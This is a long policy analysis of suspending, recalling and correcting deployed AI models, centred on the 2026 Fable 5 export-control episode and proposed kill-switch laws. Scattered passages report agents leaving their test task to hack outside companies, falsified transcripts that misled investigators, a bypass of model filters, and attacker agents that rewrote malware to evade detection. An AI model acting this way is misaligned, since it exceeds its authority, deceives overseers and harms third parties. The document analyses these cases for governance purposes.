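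Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the ban on foreigners led it to switch off both models for everyone worldwide that evening. Its other models stayed available. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could shut out researchers needed to fix the problem.

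**Legal basis.** Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can privately tell one company that it now needs an export licence. These letters require no public consultation, and the government had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the export rules fit this case poorly. Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries but restricted foreigners from every country. The law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but a person who asks Fable 5 a question sees only an answer, not the model's weights or code. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

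Commerce could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training on them. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, but noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access because existing law had not traditionally covered it.

Both sides agree that Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's filters. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials said that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. A source close to Anthropic told the broadcaster that the company had never refused to fix anything,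 and that officials had at first given no details and asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

On the day of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

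These are Anthropic's own tests, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat them. If a much weaker model can produce the same result, the demonstration added little danger. The tests do not show whether the bypass would also have worked on harder tasks, where Fable 5's underlying ability would matter. Officials claimed that it did, but the government published no evidence.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. According to S&P Global (2026), he said BIS had relied on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, and that assessing models was the job of the government's AI testing centre. He did not say what the centre had found. Four House members from both parties had already asked in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*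 (2026), whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the export statute, what evidence was required, whether other models had the same ability, and what would get the order lifted.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for tests and research. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes such promises as made in exchange for lifting the controls.

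Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it remained unclear how the remedy dealt with access by foreign nationals. The order had restricted access by nationality, but the remedy changed what the model would answer for everyone. This suggests that officials used nationality because export law covered it, rather than because it was what worried them.

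### Was the June order justified?

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026), by government relations strategist Joseph Hoefer, distinguishes two tests a government could apply when deciding whether to suspend a model. Under an added-risk test, a model qualifies for suspension if it lets an attacker do more than existing tools already allow. Anthropic's defence relied on this test. Under a capability test, a model qualifies if it can do something dangerous, even if other models can do the same. Nearly every frontier model would meet that standard.

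Hoefer gives the best argument for the government, that nobody can take back a dangerous ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. But a hosted model has not spread in that sense. Anthropic could switch it off in an evening, and only what attackers had already learned or copied would be irreversible. The precautionary argument therefore justifies a fast suspension if officials believed the bypass gave access to the model's full cyber abilities. It gives weaker support for an 18-day suspension, because comparing what the bypass allowed with what other models can do should take hours or days.

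Critics have also raised concerns about favouritism. The government reportedly had no plans to apply the same controls to other models with similar abilities. The Pentagon had earlier tried to blacklist Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, according to Rozenshtein. Later that month, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers at first, and OpenAI agreed. This suggests the government was not targeting one company, but it was a request about a new release rather than an order to shut down a public product. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treated the two companies the same way.

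The order was also never tested in court. Legion LegalTech, a company that had used Fable 5 for three days, sued to overturn it on 23 June, claiming that each day without the model threatened its survival. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. Congress has in any case exempted most export-control decisions from the law that companies usually use to challenge federal agencies.

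### The European Commission's powers

Fable 5 disappeared from Europe seven weeks before the European Commission's own enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, the Commission can now ask a developer to meet its legal duties, or to reduce a risk if an official evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm across the EU. It can also ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

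The Act applies the "serious and substantiated" condition to risk reduction but not to recall, which need only be necessary and appropriate. The Commission would probably still want an evaluation before ordering a recall, its most severe measure, since courts expect it to act proportionately. It can first open a dialogue with the developer and make any resulting promises legally binding. The developer is entitled to at least ten working days to respond unless the matter is too urgent. A developer that refuses a request risks the same maximum fine as one that fails to report a serious incident.

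The Commission does not appear to have used its powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The nearest case is the AI Office's investigation of OpenAI over Hugging Face. For an open-weight model, the Commission could do little more than stop official downloads.

### American bills for a shutdown power

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House in July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Operators would have to keep the technical means to stop them. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the homeland security secretary could determine that a "covered incident" had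 occurred and order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. Penalties for defying an order could reach $20 million a day, so a company that did so for as long as the Fable 5 order lasted would risk $360 million.

A covered incident must already have happened. The bill covers unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown instruction, a model that hides its abilities or actions from monitors, and loss of control. It defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum harm. Read literally, that could include an agent that books the wrong hotel while pursuing such a goal, although the response would have to be proportionate.

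The definition is also too narrow because it excludes anything that happens in structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have applied to the event that prompted it. It also would not have covered Fable 5, where a person got around the filters and the model did nothing on its own. Lawmakers could close the testing gap by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment.

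Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers to build a kill switch but would let them decide whether to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass it without a vote, which any senator can prevent. Rand Paul objected that an open-ended rule could affect search engines and the software that doctors use to check prescriptions (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul proposed a committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy refused. In late November the Lieu bill was still in committee, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress began in January 2027.

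### How much proof, and for how long

| Suspension | Evidence when the order came | Who decided | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenformin, 1977 | Known fatal side effect, very uncertain death toll | Health secretary | Became permanent |
| 737 MAX in the US, 2019 | Two crashes with similar flight paths | FAA | 20 months |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Suspected breaches of privacy law | Data protection authority | 4 weeks |
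| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | One reported bypass of safeguards, disputed | Commerce secretary | 18 days |

How much evidence a regulator should require before suspending a model depends on how much users would lose. In the earlier break-even example, a model was worth 100 a week to its users and a hidden fault caused losses of 1,000 a week. If the regulator suspends the model for a week, users lose 100 but avoid losses of 1,000 if the fault is real, so the suspension is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 10%. If users can fall back on an older model worth 80, they lose only 20 and the threshold drops to 2%. If the regulator can instead disable one risky function worth 5, the threshold drops to 0.5%.

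A threshold this low is justified only while the regulator is quickly learning more. Suppose officials start with a 10% chance that a bypass is serious, and comparison tests the following week reduce it to 1%. The suspension is then no longer justified, even if users can fall back on an older model. An open-ended order puts no pressure on anyone to run those tests. In American courts, temporary restraining orders issued before the other side has been heard normally expire after 14 days unless the judge extends them. An AI suspension could likewise expire after two weeks unless the regulator published its reasons and explained what the developer had to change. Italy's Garante published its conditions within two weeks. A regulator could keep the details of a bypass secret while still saying what kind of ability worried it.

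A fixed time limit could end a suspension too early. The 737 MAX needed 20 months of work, and a company could try to wait out a short order instead of fixing anything. It would be better to let regulators renew an order if they state their reasons, which the FAA could easily have done throughout the 737 MAX grounding.

### Who decides and who can appeal

The Lieu bill copies only part of aviation law's quick appeal process. When the FAA immediately suspends the certificate of a pilot or airline, the holder has 48 hours to ask the NTSB whether there is a real emergency. The board has five days to answer and can put the suspension on hold. The Lieu bill sets the same deadlines, but the appeal goes to the secretary who issued the order, and it is denied if the secretary doesn't answer in time. The company can go to a federal appeals court, but the order stays in force in the meantime. Sending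 the first appeal to a separate technical body would add an independent check without lengthening the process.

Kennedy's approach removes the danger of political misuse but relies on companies to notice problems and act against their own interests. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let its test continue despite an alert. Boeing, too, had information about the MAX that would have supported an earlier grounding. Companies can act faster than governments on problems they recognise, so a law could require them to keep a working switch and let the government order its use. Because California had its own power to suspend Cruise's permits, it could act once it no longer trusted the company's account.

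The agency that decides also needs technical staff who can assess a claim overnight. Hoefer suspects that capability tests appeal to governments partly because they are easier to run than tests of added risk, which require knowing what every other model can do. The American testing centre has the agreements and much of the expertise for this, but nobody has published a standard for which of its findings would lead to which restriction. Publishing one would also make informal pressure easier to judge. Kessler told the House that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary review process. A rarely used power can make requests effective, as it does for the FDA, but drug companies at least know the rules behind the FDA's requests.

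### Stopping part of a model and protecting its users

The Lieu bill lists steps short of a shutdown, such as slowing a system, disabling one ability, suspending particular accounts or moving users to an earlier version. Anthropic could have blocked the reported technique, removed cybersecurity functions from Fable 5 or required identity checks for them, while leaving the rest of the service running. Restricting users by nationality was a poor choice because the company could not carry it out. A regulator would have better choices in an emergency if it had asked the developer in advance which partial controls worked, and tested them.

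Partial measures depend on how well the regulator understands the fault. If it does not know whether a dangerous ability comes from one filter or from the model itself, disabling a function may leave the problem in place. If an agent is attacking outside systems, the developer should stop everything first. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* reports that Bill Gates has called a kill switch "not enough" on its own and wants continuous automated monitoring. Regulators would need monitoring anyway to know when to act and which step to choose.

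The harm to users from suspensions is likely to grow. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was suspended, and customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8. A suspension after a year could interrupt hospitals, banks and software companies that had built their systems around the model. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a shutdown without clear standards could itself cause economic harm. Smaller firms may suffer most because they tend to depend on a single model. Suspensions can also harm cyber defenders. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of Mythos 5 weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities.

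Califano's 90 days for phenformin patients are a useful precedent, but a regulator can't give users of a model under attack three months' notice, so the preparation has to come earlier. Regulators could require deployers in critical services to keep a tested fallback, and developers to keep the previous version ready to run, which would also help investigators who need old versions. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to find every product that calls a suspended model, including those that switch to the newest version automatically. It also warns that a replacement may need its own checks. A hospital that moves overnight to an untested model takes on a new risk, which a regulator should consider before ordering a full shutdown.

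## Which harms can be seen and undone after release

Even when a regulator can suspend a model, how well correction after release protects people depends on whether anyone can observe the harm, trace it to a particular model or user, stop it before much more occurs, and reverse the damage already done. The table applies these four tests to hosted models. The entries are judgements, and those for dependence and loss of skill rest on the least evidence.

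| Harm | Can anyone observe it? | Can they attribute it? | Can they stop more of it? | Can they reverse the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers and quality faults | Often, but slowly if errors are mild | Usually, from logs | Yes | Often, unless someone acted on the error |
| Fraud and cyber misuse | Partly | To an account, less often to a person | For a while | Some money, but not stolen data |
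| Crises among vulnerable users | Conversations yes, outcomes rarely | Disputed in single cases | Partly | Sometimes, but never after a death |
| Gradual dependence or loss of skill | Only in long studies | Weakly | Unclear | Unknown |
| Persuasion at scale | Campaigns yes, changed minds rarely | Often, to an operation | On that service | Rarely |
| Help with biological weapons | Requests yes, purpose rarely | To an account, sometimes a laboratory | Partly | No |
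| Agents acting outside their task | Yes, if someone searches the logs | Usually, from logs | Yes, quickly | Partly |

### Quality faults, fraud and hacking

Quality faults are the easiest to correct, because the developer can change the model or the software around it for everyone at once. OpenAI began removing the sycophantic GPT-4o update after four days, while Anthropic took 30 days to deploy a fix for its less obvious routing error. Much of the damage is also easy to repair, since a programmer can redo bad code. But someone who took a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice may not recover, and the developer probably won't hear about it. A developer with good logs could message everyone who received faulty answers, as carmakers write to the owners of recalled cars.

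An AI company's logs can show more about how a fraud was prepared than about the fraud itself. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes a network that used ChatGPT to promote a fake dating service to men in Indonesia. Advertisements sent the men to the messaging app Telegram, where they had to complete "missions" that required larger and larger payments. In internal messages, the network claimed to make thousands of dollars a day, but the payments happened outside ChatGPT and OpenAI could not verify the figure. OpenAI banned the accounts, but this did not return the victims' money.

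Stolen data is even harder to recover than money. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including one in which suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte from a technology provider. The stolen data included millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national identifiers. Banks can cancel the cards, but the identifiers are much harder to replace. The attackers also stole AI access keys, the codes that identify a paying customer to a developer. They used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so their requests would have appeared under the account of one of their victims.

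### Persuasion

In October 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that had used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for their superiors. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operatives had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked some schools into holding events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. After a Polish news report about one event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that OpenAI rated the operation 5 on its six-point scale, the highest rating it has given any campaign it disrupted.

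The progress reports gave OpenAI unusually direct evidence of who was doing what, but were a poor guide to the effects because the operatives also took credit for events they had not caused. Other campaigns have had less influence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that one built around a self-described expert community in Israel appeared to reach relatively small audiences.

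Nobody measured how many people changed their minds in any of these cases. Banning an account stops its owner from using that chatbot, but the articles stay online, and a reader who saw the original may never see a correction. A slight political slant in the model itself would be harder to detect than any of these campaigns, because there would be no operator to catch and each user would see only their own conversations.

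### Crises, dependence and lost skill

Developers can find signs of a crisis in users' conversations with a chatbot, but they rarely learn the outcome. The conversations alone may not establish what role the chatbot played, as the Raine lawsuit shows. A death is irreversible, though many people recover from a psychotic episode and a developer can make future answers safer.

Removing a model can itself upset people who have become attached to it. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested, and some compared it to losing a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days.

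Loss of skill is slower and harder to notice. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22% of those they did without it afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so something else may have caused the drop, and the tool was an image-recognition system, not a frontier model. Hospitals record how many growths each doctor finds, but few people keep comparable records of how well they write, program or argue without a chatbot.

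It is also unclear what a regulator should do after finding such an effect. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed ways for developers to respond when a released model proves dangerous, but they were unsure that these measures would work against slow social harms. Withdrawing the tool might let people regain a skill with practice, but it would not help those who had used the tool throughout their training and never had the skill.

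### Biological research with an unclear purpose

Anthropic's September 2026 report also described five cases in which scientists in state-supported programmes used Claude for research that could help someone develop a biological weapon. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic said it could not "assert that they intended harm" and added that the same information could lead to a vaccine. The trial by Hong and colleagues is of little use for judging such cases because it tested novices, not working scientists.

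Banning a scientist from using a model stops further help but can't remove what the scientist has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that containment has failed once a user has received and widely circulated a dangerous design. The developer can still do what they call remediation, which is changing the model so that it does not help the next person. Containment and remediation are both worth attempting, but for the most destructive weapons a single failure could outweigh every later success.

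### What developers have tried

O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of correction a developer can make after release: restricting particular users, limiting how often people use the model, removing or filtering some of its abilities, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting it down. They recommend choosing the triggers in advance and making some of them automatic, because software can fail faster than people can meet to decide on a response. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. But frequent false alarms would teach staff to ignore the warnings, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild measures such as filtering and a high one for a shutdown.

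Account bans are the most common correction. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. It received 398,000 appeals in the same period and overturned 42,000 bans, roughly one in ten of those appealed. The ban total counts accounts rather than people and includes breaches of any of the company's terms, so it does not measure harm.

Many of the people behind banned accounts come back. In one of the biology cases, Anthropic traced a request to a reseller that gave dozens of researchers access from a country Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the reseller's connection. The operator returned with new identities within days, and the research had resumed within weeks, according to Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell*.

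Even a temporary ban can reduce harm if returning takes long enough. Suppose a scam network works for ten days before each ban and needs three days to open new accounts. It loses three days in every 13, or 23% of its time. If the developer makes returning take 30 days, the network loses 75%. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI similarly banned the accounts of a scam operation in Cambodia and blocked new registrations. This approach works less well against someone who can spread the work across thousands of accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of under 700 each.

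Classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers, have a mixed record. They kept one bird-flu researcher away from Anthropic's strongest models, and the company estimates that the weaker ones gave him largely clerical help. In another case they let Claude Opus 5 draft a full grant application in about an hour for work on the virus family that includes smallpox, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The reseller had also set up its service so that any request Claude refused went to a competitor's more permissive model, which means one company's classifier may only move a request elsewhere.

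Stricter classifiers would block more legitimate work. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, safeguards on Claude models misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack, and its staff used open-weight models instead.

Restricted access avoids some of this because developers check who the user is as well as what they want. Anthropic now argues that developers can safely offer advanced biological abilities only to users from verified institutions, with records that let the developer find misuse later. Verification would exclude a reseller's anonymous customers, but it would help less with a scientist at a genuine institute whose purpose is unclear. Many of that reseller's customers were virologists with both civilian and military affiliations. The reseller had also used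 an option under which Anthropic stored no content, so keeping records would mean withdrawing that option from customers with good reasons to want privacy.

A rollback is quick, as the GPT-4o case showed, but it only removes faults introduced by a recent update. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may also have to withdraw earlier versions if it can't tell whether they share the problem.

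Full withdrawal was easy when few people depended on AI models. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay 16 hours after launch because it had begun posting abuse, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a science model that invented facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues feared that developers would become less willing to withdraw models once customers had built products on them. Claude Fable 5 was just as new when the government's order led Anthropic to switch it off, so these cases don't show how a developer would act if a dangerous model were a year old and supplied much of its income. O'Brien and colleagues suggest writing exceptions into contracts beforehand, so that a promise of continuous service doesn't lead a company to restore a model too soon.

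### Why open-weight models cannot be recalled

A carmaker can write to the registered owners of a faulty car, and every car eventually wears out. Nobody keeps a register of who has downloaded an open-weight model, copying the file costs almost nothing, and old copies don't degrade. The developer can publish a corrected version, but someone who wants the dangerous one has no reason to switch. O'Brien and colleagues say the corrections they propose are largely unenforceable for such models.

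Users can also remove a model's safeguards. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for versions that no longer refuse requests, according to CBS News, although many are probably variants of the same few models. Open-weight models are not far behind the best hosted ones. The Chinese developer Moonshot says its Kimi K3 trails the top American models overall but beats some of them at certain tasks.

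The developer can no longer monitor or control the model. Matias and Zhang (2026) therefore argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that incident reporting should cover every company in the chain that deploys a model. Cloud companies could help most. O'Brien and colleagues point out that large-scale AI services mostly run in cloud data centres, whose owners could identify and shut down a harmful service even if the model's developer could not. This would work against a scam that reaches a million people but not against a model on a private computer. Researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated in 2026 that locally run models could power a self-spreading program. Commercial platforms' refusals, filters and usage limits give no protection against it, according to iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM*.

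A regulator therefore has to act on open-weight models mostly before they are published. Khawam (2026) makes a similar point about export controls in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. He thinks they can still work if governments apply them at the right points. The case for testing before release is stronger for an open-weight model than for a hosted model of the same ability, but hosting is not a complete safeguard. If Anthropic's accusation is right, some of Claude's abilities have already passed to companies that publish their models' weights, and withdrawing Claude would not get them back.

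### Harm before any market exists

Post-market surveillance begins when a product is sold, but some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved models that were not for sale. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, describe how models under internal testing at OpenAI and Anthropic got out and hacked other companies. Requiring approval before sale would also have come too late, because the testing caused the harm.

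When agents leave their task during a test, the failure is among the easier ones to deal with once someone looks for it. The developer has the logs, runs every copy and can shut the agents down without inconveniencing a customer. Any data they copied may still be on the developer's own servers, where it can be deleted, whereas criminals sell the data they steal. But the developer may be the only party able to look, and OpenAI took 54 days to record the Medicare breach. Matias and Zhang add that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results, have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. The falsified transcripts from the Hugging Face breach are evidence that the problem can occur in practice.

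Most of the corrections in O'Brien and colleagues' list restrict outside customers. Only a few apply inside a developer, mainly limiting an agent's tools and independence or switching it off. These few work best if the developer sets them before the test starts.

Aviation regulates testing separately from sale. American rules confine test flights to open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic, because the people below have not agreed to take part. An equivalent rule for AI could apply whether or not a model is on the market, and require developers to run dangerous tests on networks that cannot reach the internet or have someone monitor the tests in real time with the authority to stop them.

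### Defences outside the model

Society can limit some harms without recalling a model, which is the strongest argument against treating open-weight models as uncontrollable. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of bank-transfer fraud, up to £85,000 a claim, whether or not the scammer used AI. Because the banks now bear these losses, they have a reason to stop suspicious payments. Many companies that make DNA to order check requests for dangerous sequences, which makes it harder to turn a digital design into a virus. These checks matter less for laboratories that already hold live viruses, as some in Anthropic's biology cases appeared to.

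Outside defences may also be the best answer to lost skill. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could erode their ability to recover from an emergency. Hospitals could likewise ask doctors to do some colonoscopies without AI, and schools could bar it from some exams. Neither measure requires proof of which model caused the decline.

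Supporters of open weights also claim that publishing models improves defence. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, partly because defenders need tools comparable to the attackers'. Hugging Face's experience supports this argument, because hosted models refused its requests. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Both sides have a commercial interest, because many signatories publish or distribute open-weight models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

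Evidence from cyberattacks suggests that defences will hold up better if they don't depend on recognising the attacker's tools. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware. If they had, other agents rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Anthropic thinks such attackers could, at least in theory, get around detection faster than defenders can update it. Software that recognises known malware is most exposed to this. Dividing a network into sections, so that an intruder in one cannot reach the rest, doesn't have this weakness. It also helps when there is no time to respond. One of the ShinyHunters breaches took only hours from first access to bulk theft.

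Large banks and technology companies can make such changes quickly, but a small hospital or town council may need years. Defenders would therefore benefit from a head start, like the one Anthropic's partners had with Mythos 5. The developer of an open-weight model could provide one by sharing the model with security teams for a few months, but only before publishing the weights, because afterwards attackers would have it too.

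## Divided authority over models used in every sector

Hospitals, carmakers, banks and schools can all build products on the same frontier model, but they answer to different authorities. One fault in the model can therefore produce failures in several sectors, and each authority may see too few of those failures to act.

### One fault in four places

Suppose a developer updates its model, and the new version occasionally misses the word "not" in a long document. A clinic's software for summarising patient records lists a blood thinner that the patient does not take. A car's voice assistant misreads the owner's manual and tells the driver that the car can be towed with all four wheels on the road. A bank's system reads "has not missed a payment" as a missed payment, and the bank refuses a loan. A school's marking tool deducts marks from a student for an argument she rejected in her essay.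 The table lists the authority most likely to hear of each failure.

| | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | National medical device authority, if the software counts as a device | FDA, if the software counts as a device | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, if the software counts as a device |
| Car | National vehicle authority | NHTSA | Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency |
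| Bank | National financial supervisor | Federal and state banking regulators | Financial Conduct Authority |
| School | National AI authority, from December 2027 | School district or state education department | The school, or the exams regulator for public exams |
| The model itself | AI Office | No single authority | No regulator; the AI Security Institute tests models but has no regulatory powers |

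Several of these entries are optimistic. Since 2016, American law has excluded some administrative and decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, so the clinic's tool may fall outside the FDA's authority. NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers driving systems, not advice from a manual. The loan applicant has the best chance of finding the error, because American lenders must give reasons for a refusal. But the bank would probably correct her file and do nothing more, and the teacher would probably just change the mark.

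### The European split

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the products built on them. The AI Office supervises the developers of these models. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, supervise most other AI systems. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists AI in medical devices, credit scoring and education among them.

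In July 2026 a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed those duties and changed how authority is divided between the two levels. Duties for uses such as credit scoring and education now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices on 2 August 2028. According to the law firm A&O Shearman (2026), the AI Office gained sole responsibility for any system whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. The office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. These powers apply from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

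AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists exceptions for regulated products, courts, police, border authorities and financial institutions, and CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds certain other high-risk uses. Which authority supervises a product therefore depends on who built it as well as what it does. The AI Office might supervise a school's marking tool if the model's developer had made it, unless an exception applied. If a small software company had built the same tool on the same model, the national authority would supervise it. The bank would stay with its financial supervisor in both cases.

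Many member states aren't ready for their share of the work. They had until August 2025 to name their authorities, and 16 of the 27 missed the deadline. In November 2026, the Russian site 72news.ru, relaying a Politico report, said that Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia still had none and that ten others had taken only preliminary decisions. On those figures, 11 countries have settled the question. The law professor Thibault Schrepel mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half apply the AI Act. In *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (2026), he concludes that differences in enforcement now test the single market more than differences in rules.

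The postponed duties give slow governments more time, but other rules already apply. An EU ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that national authorities and the AI Office will both enforce it, and that there is a dedicated complaint tool for systems within the AI Office's remit. A victim of an app outside that remit can sue, but if her country has no authority, she may have nowhere to send a complaint.

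The AI Office has started to use its powers with few staff. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). According to the European Parliament's summary of the Omnibus, the Commission will give the office adequate staff, money and equipment. On 29 August the office sent its first binding requests for information. One set asked developers about safety, including how they monitor models after release, and another asked more than 30 companies about training data and copyright, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

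The Act does link the two levels. If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. National authorities must also pass reports of serious incidents to the Commission. But under the Act as first adopted, makers of AI medical devices report injuries under device law and use the AI Act's channel only for breaches of fundamental rights. An injury caused by the clinic's software and an unfair mark at the school would therefore go into different reporting systems even after 2028.

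### American agencies, states and the White House

American sector agencies have strong powers over products but little room to extend them. In 2024 the Supreme Court overturned the Chevron doctrine, under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* explains that this makes it harder for agencies to regulate AI by writing new rules under old laws. If the FDA declared that every tool for summarising medical records was a device, a company would now have a better chance of overturning that decision in court.

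State laws regulate developers directly, but mostly for catastrophic risks. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* compares four of them. California's and New York's centre on safety frameworks and incident reports, Illinois's adds yearly independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut's covers internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. None of the four would bring a refused loan or an unfair mark to anyone's attention. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reports that on 18 November California recommended further legislation on safety standards, emergencies and continuing oversight of developers. The law professor David Rubenstein argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* (2026) that states have a moral duty to act unless Congress does.

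The federal government has meanwhile tried to limit state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The department has since folded that group's work into its Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on 5 November. According to the National Law Review, the new group coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and can ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open one. It could notice that a health case and a banking case involve the same model, but only after somebody suspects an offence.

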